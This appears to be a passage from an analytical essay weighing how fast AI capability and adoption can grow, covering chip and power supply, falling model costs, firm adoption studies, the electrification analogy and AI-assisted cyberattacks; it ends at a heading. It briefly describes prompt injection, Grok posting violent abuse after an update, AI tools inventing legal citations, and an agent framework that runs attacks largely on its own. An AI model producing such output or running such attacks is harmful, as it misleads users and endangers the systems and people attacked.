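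The trial is therefore good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but very weak evidence that they gave no help. It provides no evidence about what experts can do with AI, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. It also doesn't show what would make models more helpful to novices. A model that can already explain the written procedure may need practice with real equipment, or it may only need a camera to detect what the novice is doing wrong. A need for practice would support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, while adding a camera would be an ordinary product improvement. Robots that ran their own experiments could provide the practice, but the pace would depend on how quickly people built the robots.

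### The personal-assistant test

People often cite one development that would change Narayanan's mind. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, Narayanan would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The original conversation between Cotra and Narayanan broadly confirms this, but it was Cotra who proposed the test. She described an assistant that could send emails and book flights, and that worked well enough for Narayanan to want to use it. He replied that this "would definitely be a big shift".

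He promised to change his evaluation on a slightly different condition. He listed barriers that had held such assistants back, including unreliability, cost, missing context and prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page or in an email adds instructions that the model may follow. If developers overcame all of these within one or two years, even for one application, he would want to understand how it had happened so quickly. Requiring only one application makes the condition easier to meet than the paraphrase suggests. He also accepted that closing the gap between capability and reliability does not logically have to take long, although he thinks it probably will.

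The assistant had evidently not arrived by November 2025, when the joint essay with the *AI 2027* team still treated reliable flight booking as unsolved. In May 2026, he and several co-authors examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for $917. They criticised Google for withholding the code and for describing a prompt of many thousands of lines as a single prompt. But they also counted the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Simple operating systems are common student projects with public examples, and a crash during development harms nobody, so the project does little to show that an agent can be trusted with someone's inbox.

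With 2026 almost over, the test has no clear result because neither Cotra nor Narayanan said how many errands an assistant would have to complete or how often it could fail. It is also a poor test of the feedback loop. An assistant that worked immediately for its users might have learned from millions of earlier customers' failed bookings, and its success would then confirm that models improve through use. In the same conversation, Narayanan suggested a better test, which is whether developers can build a real-world ability entirely or mostly in a laboratory. His examples were driving, planning a wedding, and drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.

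## How fast chips, power and robots can grow

Even if a model can learn everything it needs in a laboratory, developers need chips to train it and run experiments, so the supply of chips limits how fast capability can rise. They also need chips for inference (running finished models for users), so the supply limits how many people can use a new capability.

A new method may run into only one of these limits. DeepSeek's R1 took little more computation to train than V3, so a chip shortage could hardly have delayed it. But reasoning models are expensive to run because they write out long chains of reasoning. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's o3, which in its most expensive setting cost about $3,000 per task on an earlier version of the ARC-AGI puzzles.

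### How fast the supply grows

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), performance per chip has risen 1.6-fold a year since 2015, so the number of chips sold has probably also grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2024.

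AI chip production can grow only as fast as its slowest step. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which TSMC joins to the processor in a single package. According to industry estimates used by Epoch AI, TSMC's capacity for this packaging rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. That is very fast for heavy industry, but growth slowed from roughly 2.6-fold in the first year to 1.9-fold in the second.

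Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint by late 2025. All three memory producers had already sold most of their 2026 supply, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. The price of renting an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, rose by around 30% after November because customers who could not get newer chips turned to old ones. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that chip production now limits the whole expansion and that new factories take years to build.

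Financing may also become a limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding at the same rate. Epoch AI still thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading AI developers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computation at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

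Data centres can grow faster than chip factories. Colossus 1, owned by SpaceXAI, had the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 and twice as much in February 2025. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 launched. By November 2026, the largest site was Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

AI data centres can only run as many chips as they can power. An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load. By late 2025, the world's AI data centres had a total power capacity in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to peak demand in the state of New York. New chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, but if total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the electricity needed still grows about 1.8-fold. Data centres can meet this demand for a while by taking a larger share of the existing supply, but eventually someone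 has to build new power stations and lines, which usually takes much longer than filling a building with chips.

Chips, power and robots grow slowly compared with how fast software improves. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks later. The computing power of newly sold chips rises by only about a fifth in ten weeks, so a developer can release several versions of a model using much the same machines. But that computing power still doubles every nine months, which is far faster than older infrastructure grows, and America's total physical output takes decades to double.

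### What slower hardware growth would do to capability

Training computation has grown about fivefold a year on the estimate used earlier, which is faster than the supply of chips has grown. Developers did this by spending more and by putting a larger share of their chips into the biggest training runs. They can't increase that share forever, so growth in training computation should eventually slow towards the growth in chip supply.

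Slower growth in physical computation would have a moderate effect on capability. If physical computation grew only 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold instead of the 15-fold assumed earlier. Since capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, progress would slow to ln 7.5 / ln 15, or about 74%, of its former speed. The Epoch Capabilities Index would then rise by about 10 points a year instead of 14. If the largest runs instead grew as fast as the largest data centres, about 3.3-fold a year, the index would rise by about 12 points a year.

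This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate with fewer chips for experiments, which may be too optimistic. Even so, a chip shortage would mainly slow steady progress and do little to prevent a jump in efficiency.

### A method that needs 100 times more computation

Suppose a new method lets a model handle a legal dispute well, but each case takes 100 times as much computation as the old model used. The model is capable as soon as training ends, but few people can afford it at first. If the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of *f* each year, it takes ln 100 / ln *f* years for a case to cost what it did with the old model.

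Epoch AI measured *f* by tracking the price of the cheapest model that reached a given score on a benchmark. In March 2023, OpenAI charged an average of $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 did better than GPT-4 on a set of graduate-level science questions, at $0.12 per million tokens. Across six benchmarks and many score levels, the price fell by a median of 50-fold a year, ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold. At the median rate, the cost of the legal model would fall to the old cost in 1.2 years.

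Gundlach, Lynch and their co-authors at MIT found that costs fell only 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, the drop would take two to three years. They measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token. This matters for reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. Epoch AI left those models out. For the models it included, it found that the cost of whole evaluations fell at a similar rate to the price per token, so the choice of measure explains little of the gap for those models.

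Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that prices fell unusually fast in the technology's first years, which their data from April 2024 to November 2025 don't cover. Epoch AI's results make this doubtful, because its median rate rose to 200-fold when it used only data after January 2024. The number of models is a better explanation. Gundlach and colleagues had almost ten times as many per benchmark, whereas Epoch AI accepted trends based on as few as four points, which can easily produce a line that is too steep.

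*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) is much less encouraging. It estimates that the posted price per token, adjusted for quality, fell by roughly 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. It covers prices across the market, while the other two studies follow the cheapest models, so it tells us more about typical prices and less about what a careful buyer could pay.

| What falls in price | Yearly fall | Time for a 100-fold fall |
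|---|---|---|
| Computation, from better chips alone | 1.3-fold | 17 years |
| Posted price per token, adjusted for quality (*The Price of Intelligence*) | about 1.6-fold | 9 years |
| Fixed benchmark score, from better algorithms alone (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3-fold | 4 years |
| Fixed benchmark score, all causes (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | 2 to 3 years |
| Fixed benchmark score, median (Epoch AI) | 50-fold | 1.2 years |
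| The same, with data since January 2024 (Epoch AI) | 200-fold | 10 months |

Better chips contribute little to the fast fall in prices. Most of it comes from smaller models, better training and other software improvements, with some help from competition. Prices fall fastest for the newest abilities. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. The legal model's ability would be new, so the faster estimates may fit it better.

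However, *The Price of Intelligence* finds that the price per completed task did not fall from January to July 2026. Seven months is a short period, but it included a severe chip shortage, and developers have little reason to cut prices when they can sell all the output they can produce.

A law firm would compare the new model's cost with a lawyer's, so the old model's cost may be the wrong target. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, frontier models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. A method 100 times as expensive would cost three times as much as a person. Its price would match a person's after about eight months if it fell 5-fold a year, or after three to four months if it fell 50-fold a year. This comparison understates the model's cost, because the model fails half of these tasks and someone has to check its work. Still,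 needing 100 times more computation would more plausibly keep a valuable ability out of ordinary use for months than for decades.

A low price also doesn't guarantee enough chips for everyone. To run as many legal cases as before, providers would need 100 times the capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold because newer systems have better memory and faster links between chips. At those rates, chips alone would take three to five years to provide the capacity. If software also became three times as efficient each year, the wait at the faster rate would fall to about 21 months. Until then, providers would have to ration the model, most likely by price.

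### A method that needs less computation

If a new method needs only a tenth of the computation per task, a provider can get ten times as much work from its existing chips once it installs the software. Gaining that capacity by buying chips would take about two and a half years at 2.6-fold annual growth. The industry had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, and leading chips stay useful for training frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after their release, so a more efficient method could run on a large stock of existing chips.

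The effect of an efficiency gain depends on whether it comes in training or inference. If training needs less compute, a developer can use the same chips to train a much more capable model, but users do not necessarily pay less for it. If inference needs less compute, the same ability can reach many more people. A method that improved both would raise capability and spread it at the same time. Limits on chips and power therefore slow change least when a jump in capability comes from greater efficiency, as Byrnes expects from a brain-like algorithm.

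Some of the gain might disappear in practice. Memory and the links between chips often limit inference more than arithmetic does, so a method that saves only arithmetic may yield much less than a tenfold gain. People also use AI more when it gets cheaper. In March 2026, Google announced TurboQuant, an algorithm that reduces the memory AI needs, and memory makers' share prices fell. The prices soon recovered, and The Economist reports that forecasters still expected a memory shortage.

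Gains in efficiency could also weaken the advantage of countries with more chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If its operators learned a method that made computing 14 times more efficient, it could do what Colossus 2 can do today. The United States could use the same method and keep its relative lead, but export controls on chips would no longer stop China from reaching today's American level.

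The two uses of chips overlap inside an AI laboratory, because a developer can run its models as researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats a gain in efficiency as a larger population of AI researchers on the same chips. In its model, a company whose AI can do more kinds of research but is no more efficient spreads its chips thinly over more tasks. A company with very efficient AI that can do only some of the tasks has to wait for people to do the rest. Progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough.

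Tadepalli finds that recent progress probably meets the condition for capability and only just meets the one for efficiency (a return of 1.07, where the threshold is 1). Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. He leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, so these percentages reflect only whether AI could replace human researchers, and other obstacles may matter more.

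### Robots and factories

The gradual-change view seems strongest for physical work, which software cannot do by itself. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories. It thinks advanced AI could overcome these barriers by helping with engineering and bureaucracy.

Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, goes much further in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He assumes an AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. He argues that such an AI could also control machines, because remote jobs already demand spatial reasoning and real-time control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers have had to program every movement in advance, at great expense. An AI that could see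 and plan would remove much of that expense.

Humanoid robots are becoming affordable. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labor around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. If it replaced only one 40-hour job, it would need about 25 weeks, plus the time to cover electricity, repairs and installation. Even then it would be an excellent investment if it could do the job.

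Today's robots can do only a limited range of physical work, such as folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes, and Binder puts production of autonomous robots near zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's feedback loop is also slowest for robots, because a small number of them collects little experience. Refitting factories adds another delay. Companies designed today's factories around human hands, so a humanoid robot may be able to take over a workstation without changes to it, but larger savings would come from redesigning the factory, as happened with electricity.

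Binder estimates growth after that point from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. He adds the robots and chips that would replace workers, then calculates the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. In his calculation, which uses 2017 production methods and covers 402 industries, output doubles roughly every year. Today people consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building more factories is pointless without workers to staff them. If robots could staff them, owners could reinvest nearly everything, and reinvesting only half would still double output every 20 months.

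Binder responds to the usual objections about construction and materials. Even with construction delays, the economy would double in well under two years. Mining is about 1% of output, so if minerals became ten times as expensive, total costs would rise by about 9%. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

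His answer on permits is less convincing. He argues that if one state bans the robots, the next will welcome them and grow rich. But a permissive state would also need chips, and those depend on TSMC, ASML and a few memory makers in countries with their own rules. AI could draft a permit application in an afternoon, but the company would still have to wait for a hearing or a safety test. That delay differs from a steel shortage because it doesn't show up in input-output tables, which record what industries buy.

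The chip industry offers a rough check on Binder's figures. With enormous demand and plenty of money, it has increased the number of AI chips about 1.6-fold a year, doubling it about every 18 months. That is close to his estimate with construction delays, and the industry managed it with human workers. But it grew partly by taking memory from the makers of phones, cars and games consoles, and an entire economy could not expand by taking supplies from someone else.

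Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for even faster growth, with an industrial economy that doubles every week. They describe a progression from people working under AI direction to machines that copy themselves, and finally to factories that build things atom by atom. Nobody has built a factory of that last kind, so weekly doubling remains speculation. The first stage is easier to imagine because it needs no new robots. An electrician, for example, could already follow an AI's instructions through a headset.

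Growth on Binder's path also starts more slowly than his headline suggests. From today's small base, total production would take several years to double even after human-level AI arrives. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, and robot production would reach tens of millions of units within a few years. Binder calls a few years of delay a rounding error, since nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But those years would be most of the time governments have to retrain workers and rewrite safety rules.

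## How fast firms, workers and professions take AI up

A chip shortage may keep a new ability expensive for a year or two, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay to come afterwards, while organisations adapt. They compare this to the electrification of factories, which took about 40 years to get halfway.

### What the electric motor had to wait for

Edison's light bulb dates from 1879 and his first central generating stations from about 1881. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, used the slow spread of electricity that followed to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. David (1990) found that electricity supplied about 5% of mechanical power in factories around 1900 and took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. Homes were no quicker, with only 3% having electric lighting at the turn of the century, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the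 Computer, and ChatGPT*. In an earlier version of the argument, David (1989) imagined people in 1900 seeing dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

The delay came mostly from the buildings. A steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine. Owners stacked the floors around it and drove every machine by belts that all moved at the same speed, according to the History News Network. Many owners first replaced only the steam engine, using a large electric motor, and gained almost nothing, according to Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. The gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, and managers could place machines in the order materials passed through them. But owners had little reason to tear down old mills that still made money. The new design looks obvious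 now but took decades to arrive, as Newport notes in *On the Dynamo and Email*.

A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps all its meetings and approvals is much like a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. The analogy is a weaker guide to timing. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, AI is now about where electricity was in 1885, when even an enthusiast would have found little effect on output. The analogy therefore predicts weak productivity figures today, but a disappointing technology would produce them too. Krugman accepts electrification as a good comparison but wants equal weight given to other episodes, including the computer-driven productivity boom of the 1990s, which ended disappointingly early.

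Productivity statistics can also hide progress while firms reorganize. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that a new general-purpose technology needs large investments that national accounts barely record, such as new processes and skills. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a week. It assigns ten of them to redesign the work for a year, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though those ten are building something valuable. If all 100 then return to production and make 115 units a week, measured productivity jumps by 28%. That overstates the gain, because the statistics did not count the redesign as an investment. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like a J.

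Official productivity figures lagged for a long time with computers. In their 2018 working paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson put American productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, so official statistics were still falling behind by about 0.3% a year decades after computers had reached most offices. The effect of AI was small but growing in 2017. Anyone who uses the J-curve to explain weak results from AI today still needs separate evidence that firms are making the hidden investments.

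### Why measures of adoption disagree

In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 39.4% of American adults under 65 told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI. Margondai and colleagues report that this was nearly double the share who used a personal computer three years after its introduction. But most of the AI users used it rarely. In a talk, Narayanan notes that the same research implies people used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, raising labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both productivity figures assume that an hour of work with AI produces about a quarter more than an hour without it. At that rate, people would have to use AI in 40% of work hours to raise productivity by 10%.

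The comparison with personal computers also makes AI adoption look faster than it should, because a computer cost thousands of dollars and a chatbot is free to try. ChatGPT's first users were people who try anything new. It reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million.

Regular use at work is less common than these totals suggest. By late 2025, 21% of American workers told the Pew Research Center that they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. The share was much higher in some occupations. In a survey that the AI Futures Project cites, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

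Firms are adopting AI steadily. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using it rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, or half a percentage point a month. At that pace, half of American firms would use AI after another 56 months, in March 2031. Because the shares are rounded, it could take anywhere from under four years to more than six. New technologies also tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, with adoption fastest in the middle. If the odds that a firm uses AI keep growing by the same factor every eight months, half of firms would use it by late 2029.

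Even if half of firms used AI, that would not show how heavily they used it, because the survey counts a plumber who drafts quotes with a chatbot the same as a bank that has reorganised its call centres. Suppose an economy has 90 firms of five workers and ten firms of 200. If all the large firms and 12% of the small ones use AI, only 21% of firms are users, but they employ 84% of the workers. If those workers spend 5% of their time with AI, it is used in about 4% of work hours. All three figures are correct, so a writer can choose the one that suits the argument. Firms may also not know what their staff do with chatbots, which would make the official count too low.

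David's figures measured electricity's share of the power that factories used. The closest equivalent for AI is its share of work hours, and on that measure AI in 2024 was about where electric motors were in 1900 or earlier.

Large companies have moved faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of firms with over $1 billion in revenue are extending AI agents across their business, up from 27% a year earlier. Spending has grown fastest. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects the current rate of sales over a full year, rose from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion in five months.

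| Measure | Earlier | Later | Growth at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American workers who do some work with AI | 16% (late 2024) | 21% (late 2025) | 1.3-fold |
| American firms that use AI | 18% (November 2025) | 22% (July 2026) | 1.35-fold |
| Large firms extending AI agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) | 1.5-fold |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue | $9 billion | $47 billion five months later | about 50-fold |

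New customers alone can hardly explain a fivefold rise in five months, so existing users must have spent much more or moved their spending from Anthropic's rivals. The AI Futures Project thinks willingness to pay may be the simplest measure of how much AI matters to its users. One advantage is that people rarely pay for something they have stopped using. But even if every customer were American, $47 billion would be less than 0.2% of annual American output, and a company can spend heavily on AI long before it knows what it is getting in return.

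### Where the time goes inside a company

Software companies have less reason than most to adopt AI slowly, since their staff understand the tools and AI is better at programming than at nearly anything else. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one such company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a twelve-month goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound for the industry.

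The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then reached 1.5 times its pre-AI level after three months and about twice its pre-AI level after nine.

AI probably did not cause the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer with others in the same month, the gain shrank to 46%, which they take as their main estimate. Two stricter methods give gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though such methods tend to understate an effect that builds up with use. If developers had simply split their work to meet the target, the pull requests would have become smaller, but they did not.

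The age of the code mattered more than the seniority of the developer. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could have been due to chance. AI seems to have helped little in the oldest part of the product, which dates from 2012, just as electric motors helped little in buildings designed for steam power.

Faster programming then overloaded the next step, code review. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. Anthropic had the same problem. This company solved it mainly by having software review the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented on far fewer pull requests.

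Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such a bottleneck, but perhaps not that a company could remove it in under a year. The company did so partly by accepting less human checking, and a hospital cannot lower its standards for checking prescriptions so easily. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is reassuring, but slower damage, such as code that nobody understands, would not show up in that figure.

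The company's bills also show why AI revenue is a poor guide to output. Its monthly spending on Anthropic's coding tool rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Spending on the tool per pull request therefore rose roughly twelvefold. Developers may have started giving it harder work, or using it wastefully because the company was paying.

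AI can increase coding much more than it increases the software that reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while releases of new software rose by only 30% and downloads did not keep pace. The gap between coding and releases could arise if coding were 36% of the work needed for a release. Making that part 2.8 times as fast would cut the total time to 77% of what it was, allowing 30% more releases. The other 64% might be deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what goes wrong. Developers cannot speed up downloads, because users have only so much time for new programs.

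McKinsey finds that the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%, even as many more large firms extended their use of agents. This could be the bottom of a J-curve, before the gains arrive. It could also mean that competitors adopted the same tools and passed the savings on to customers, or that the agents don't yet do much.

### How a capability jump can shorten the work

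A better model can take much less work to adopt. The AI Futures Project contrasts a sepsis-prediction tool with a chatbot. A hospital's medical director who wants the sepsis tool has to spend long hours in meetings, pay the supplier millions, hire experts to connect the tool to the hospital's systems and send doctors to training sessions, whereas a doctor can use the chatbot by typing a question. The Project cites one study that found 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another that found AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this use bypassed the users' institutions, and some of it broke company policy.

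Narayanan and Kapoor read the medical evidence differently. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but that figure included doctors using software to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys behind the 12% and the 76% must have asked different questions or reached different doctors, and neither number can safely be used to infer a trend. An author on the AI Futures Project's side, who is a doctor, types in a treatment plan and asks the AI to check it for red flags. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of such uses because even an unreliable model can help catch mistakes.

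The two sides disagree about how much this changes medicine. A doctor who consults a chatbot between patients benefits from a new model on the day it comes out. But the hospital has not reorganized its work, much like the factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors but kept their old drive shafts. It still has the same appointments, forms and staff, so the chatbot improves some decisions but saves little money.

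A larger jump in capability might also help with the hospital's own systems. A model that could read the old databases, write the software to connect them and train the staff would do most of the work that outside experts now charge for. It still could not approve its own use, and someone would still have to be liable for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor count malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation among the barriers that would remain.

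### How a capability jump can delay commitment

Rapid progress also gives a firm a good reason to hold back. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies the principle from finance that the right to invest later is itself worth money. A firm that installs AI throughout its claims department today pays integration costs it cannot recover. If much better models arrive next year, its system may need another expensive rebuild to use the full improvement. A firm that waits can choose after it has seen the new models, but it learns nothing about using AI in the meantime. It can instead run a pilot, which costs little and teaches it something without committing it to a full installation.

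In Tewari's model, a firm's gain from AI in each period is its skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the technology. One of his examples starts with a skill of 0.8, technology at 1 and an installation cost of 2. Using the system raises the firm's skill to 1.0, and the firm values next period's gains at 95% of today's. If it expects the technology to reach 1.8 and its system can absorb a fifth of the improvement, the value of installing now is

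0.8 × 1 − 2 + 0.95 × 1.0 × (1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = −0.098

A pilot costs 0.12 and raises skill to 1.2 but produces nothing in the first period. The firm then installs the system only if the technology has turned out good enough to justify the cost.

| Expected technology | Share of improvement an installed system absorbs | Install now | Run a pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
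| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

In the rows with 20%, faster expected progress turns installation from a small loss into a small profit. But the pilot's advantage over installation grows from about 0.2 to 0.7, because nearly all the benefit of the extra progress goes to firms that have not yet committed to a system. When systems are easy to upgrade, installing at once is best in both cases. Chatbots spread so easily partly because the provider can replace the model without the customer paying for new integration.

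In the model, a firm that only waited still has a skill of 0.8, so installation pays only if the technology reaches at least 2.5. For a firm that ran a good pilot, the threshold is 1.67. If a new training method suddenly raised the technology to 2, the firm that ran the pilot would install it and the other would not. An industry where many firms had run pilots could therefore look hesitant for years and then adopt quickly, while an industry that had done nothing would have to start learning. Researchers cannot easily tell from adoption surveys whether a firm ran a useful pilot or a demonstration that taught it nothing.

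Tewari's numbers are invented, and he works for a firm that invests in AI. His main model also leaves out competition, though he grants that a firm may have to move early if it would lose customers by waiting. The model adds to the gradual-change view a cause of delay that gets stronger as AI improves faster. But this effect depends on firms expecting further progress. After one large jump, they would lose this reason to wait if they expected nothing better soon.

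### Whether cautious or aggressive users set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor's most detailed evidence of slow adoption comes from high-stakes decisions about individuals. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes at length, they describe about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most applied regression, a decades-old statistical technique, to a small set of hand-picked facts, and none used transformers. They think adoption in these fields lags decades behind invention, largely because nobody can test a complex model in every situation where it might be used. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis failed for this reason, and it also overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

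Safety may not fully explain why courts don't use transformers to assess defendants. When an agency knows only a dozen facts about a defendant, regression may predict about as well as a far larger model, and officials can explain it in court. In that case, the lack of transformers is weak evidence of how slowly courts would adopt a method that worked much better.

The AI Futures Project expects the most aggressive adopters to set the pace instead. Its counterexample is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an untested update in July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. Its owner took it down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it for facts. Companies that behave like this do not wait decades for safety evidence. The Project considers tools for predicting recidivism and sepsis outdated examples from the 2010s, when they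 were among the few things AI seemed good for.

People's tolerance of Grok as an unreliable source of facts doesn't show that they would let it sentence anyone. But the two kinds of use are harder to separate than Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence suggests. A court may refuse for 20 years to let a language model estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, while the defence lawyer uses one to write the argument for release. AI then influences the risky decision even though a person formally makes it. Some lawyers have already filed briefs citing cases that their AI had made up.

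Even so, a few aggressive adopters do not raise an economic average much on their own. If a tenth of accounting firms double their output per worker and the rest change nothing, the industry's output per worker rises by 10%. It rises further only if the fast firms take customers from the slow ones or pressure them to change. Accounting clients can switch firms within a year or two, but a hospital that wants its neighbour's patients needs beds, nurses and a licence, so a cautious hospital can survive for a long time. The AI Futures Project is mostly concerned with laboratories, governments and armed forces, which can matter without raising any economic average.

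A profession that looks easy to automate may not shrink. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised that we stop training radiologists, because he thought it completely obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters still expect radiology to grow for decades, although nobody has identified an ability that explains why. He suspects that a job involves more than the tasks a model can be tested on.

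In law, competition could cancel out the gains from fast AI adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to turn higher productivity into an arms race. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many motions, the lawyers produce more but neither client is better off. The judge also has twice as many motions to read, so the case may take longer.

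## Effects that do not wait for wide adoption

A few attackers can take a ministry's services offline, even though a few aggressive adopters can barely move an economic average. Developers running their own unreleased models, and some users inside governments and armed forces, can also cause large effects without anyone else changing how they work.

### Attackers skip most of the chain

Narayanan and Kapoor made their concession about attackers in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay dated 21 May 2026 that the Knight First Amendment Institute also published. Their argument about misuse depends on both the balance between attackers and defenders and resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

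Unreliability also limits attackers much less than it limits products, so a model that is far too unreliable for a hospital to use may still be good enough for attacking hospitals. A food-delivery app that fails one time in five loses its customers, but a criminal whose tool fails 19 times in 20 can try more targets. With a 5% chance of success against each of 100 independent targets, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

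Several governments reported AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026. The European Commission detected one on 22 October and temporarily shut down several applications, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its export-permit system on 25 November. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools had enabled an attack that forced some welfare and pensions services offline. These statements don't show how much AI contributed to the attacks. The Canadian government did not identify the attackers. It said many of the techniques were well known but that AI helped attackers find and use them faster.

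The tools can spread without any organisation formally adopting them. The EU's cybersecurity service reportedly found that the Commission's attackers had used ARTEX, an open-source program in which a language model runs attacks largely on its own. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that Microsoft has since found hackers linked to China and North Korea using ARTEX. Defenders can use it too, because it is a framework for testing a network's defences.

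### What simulated attacks measure

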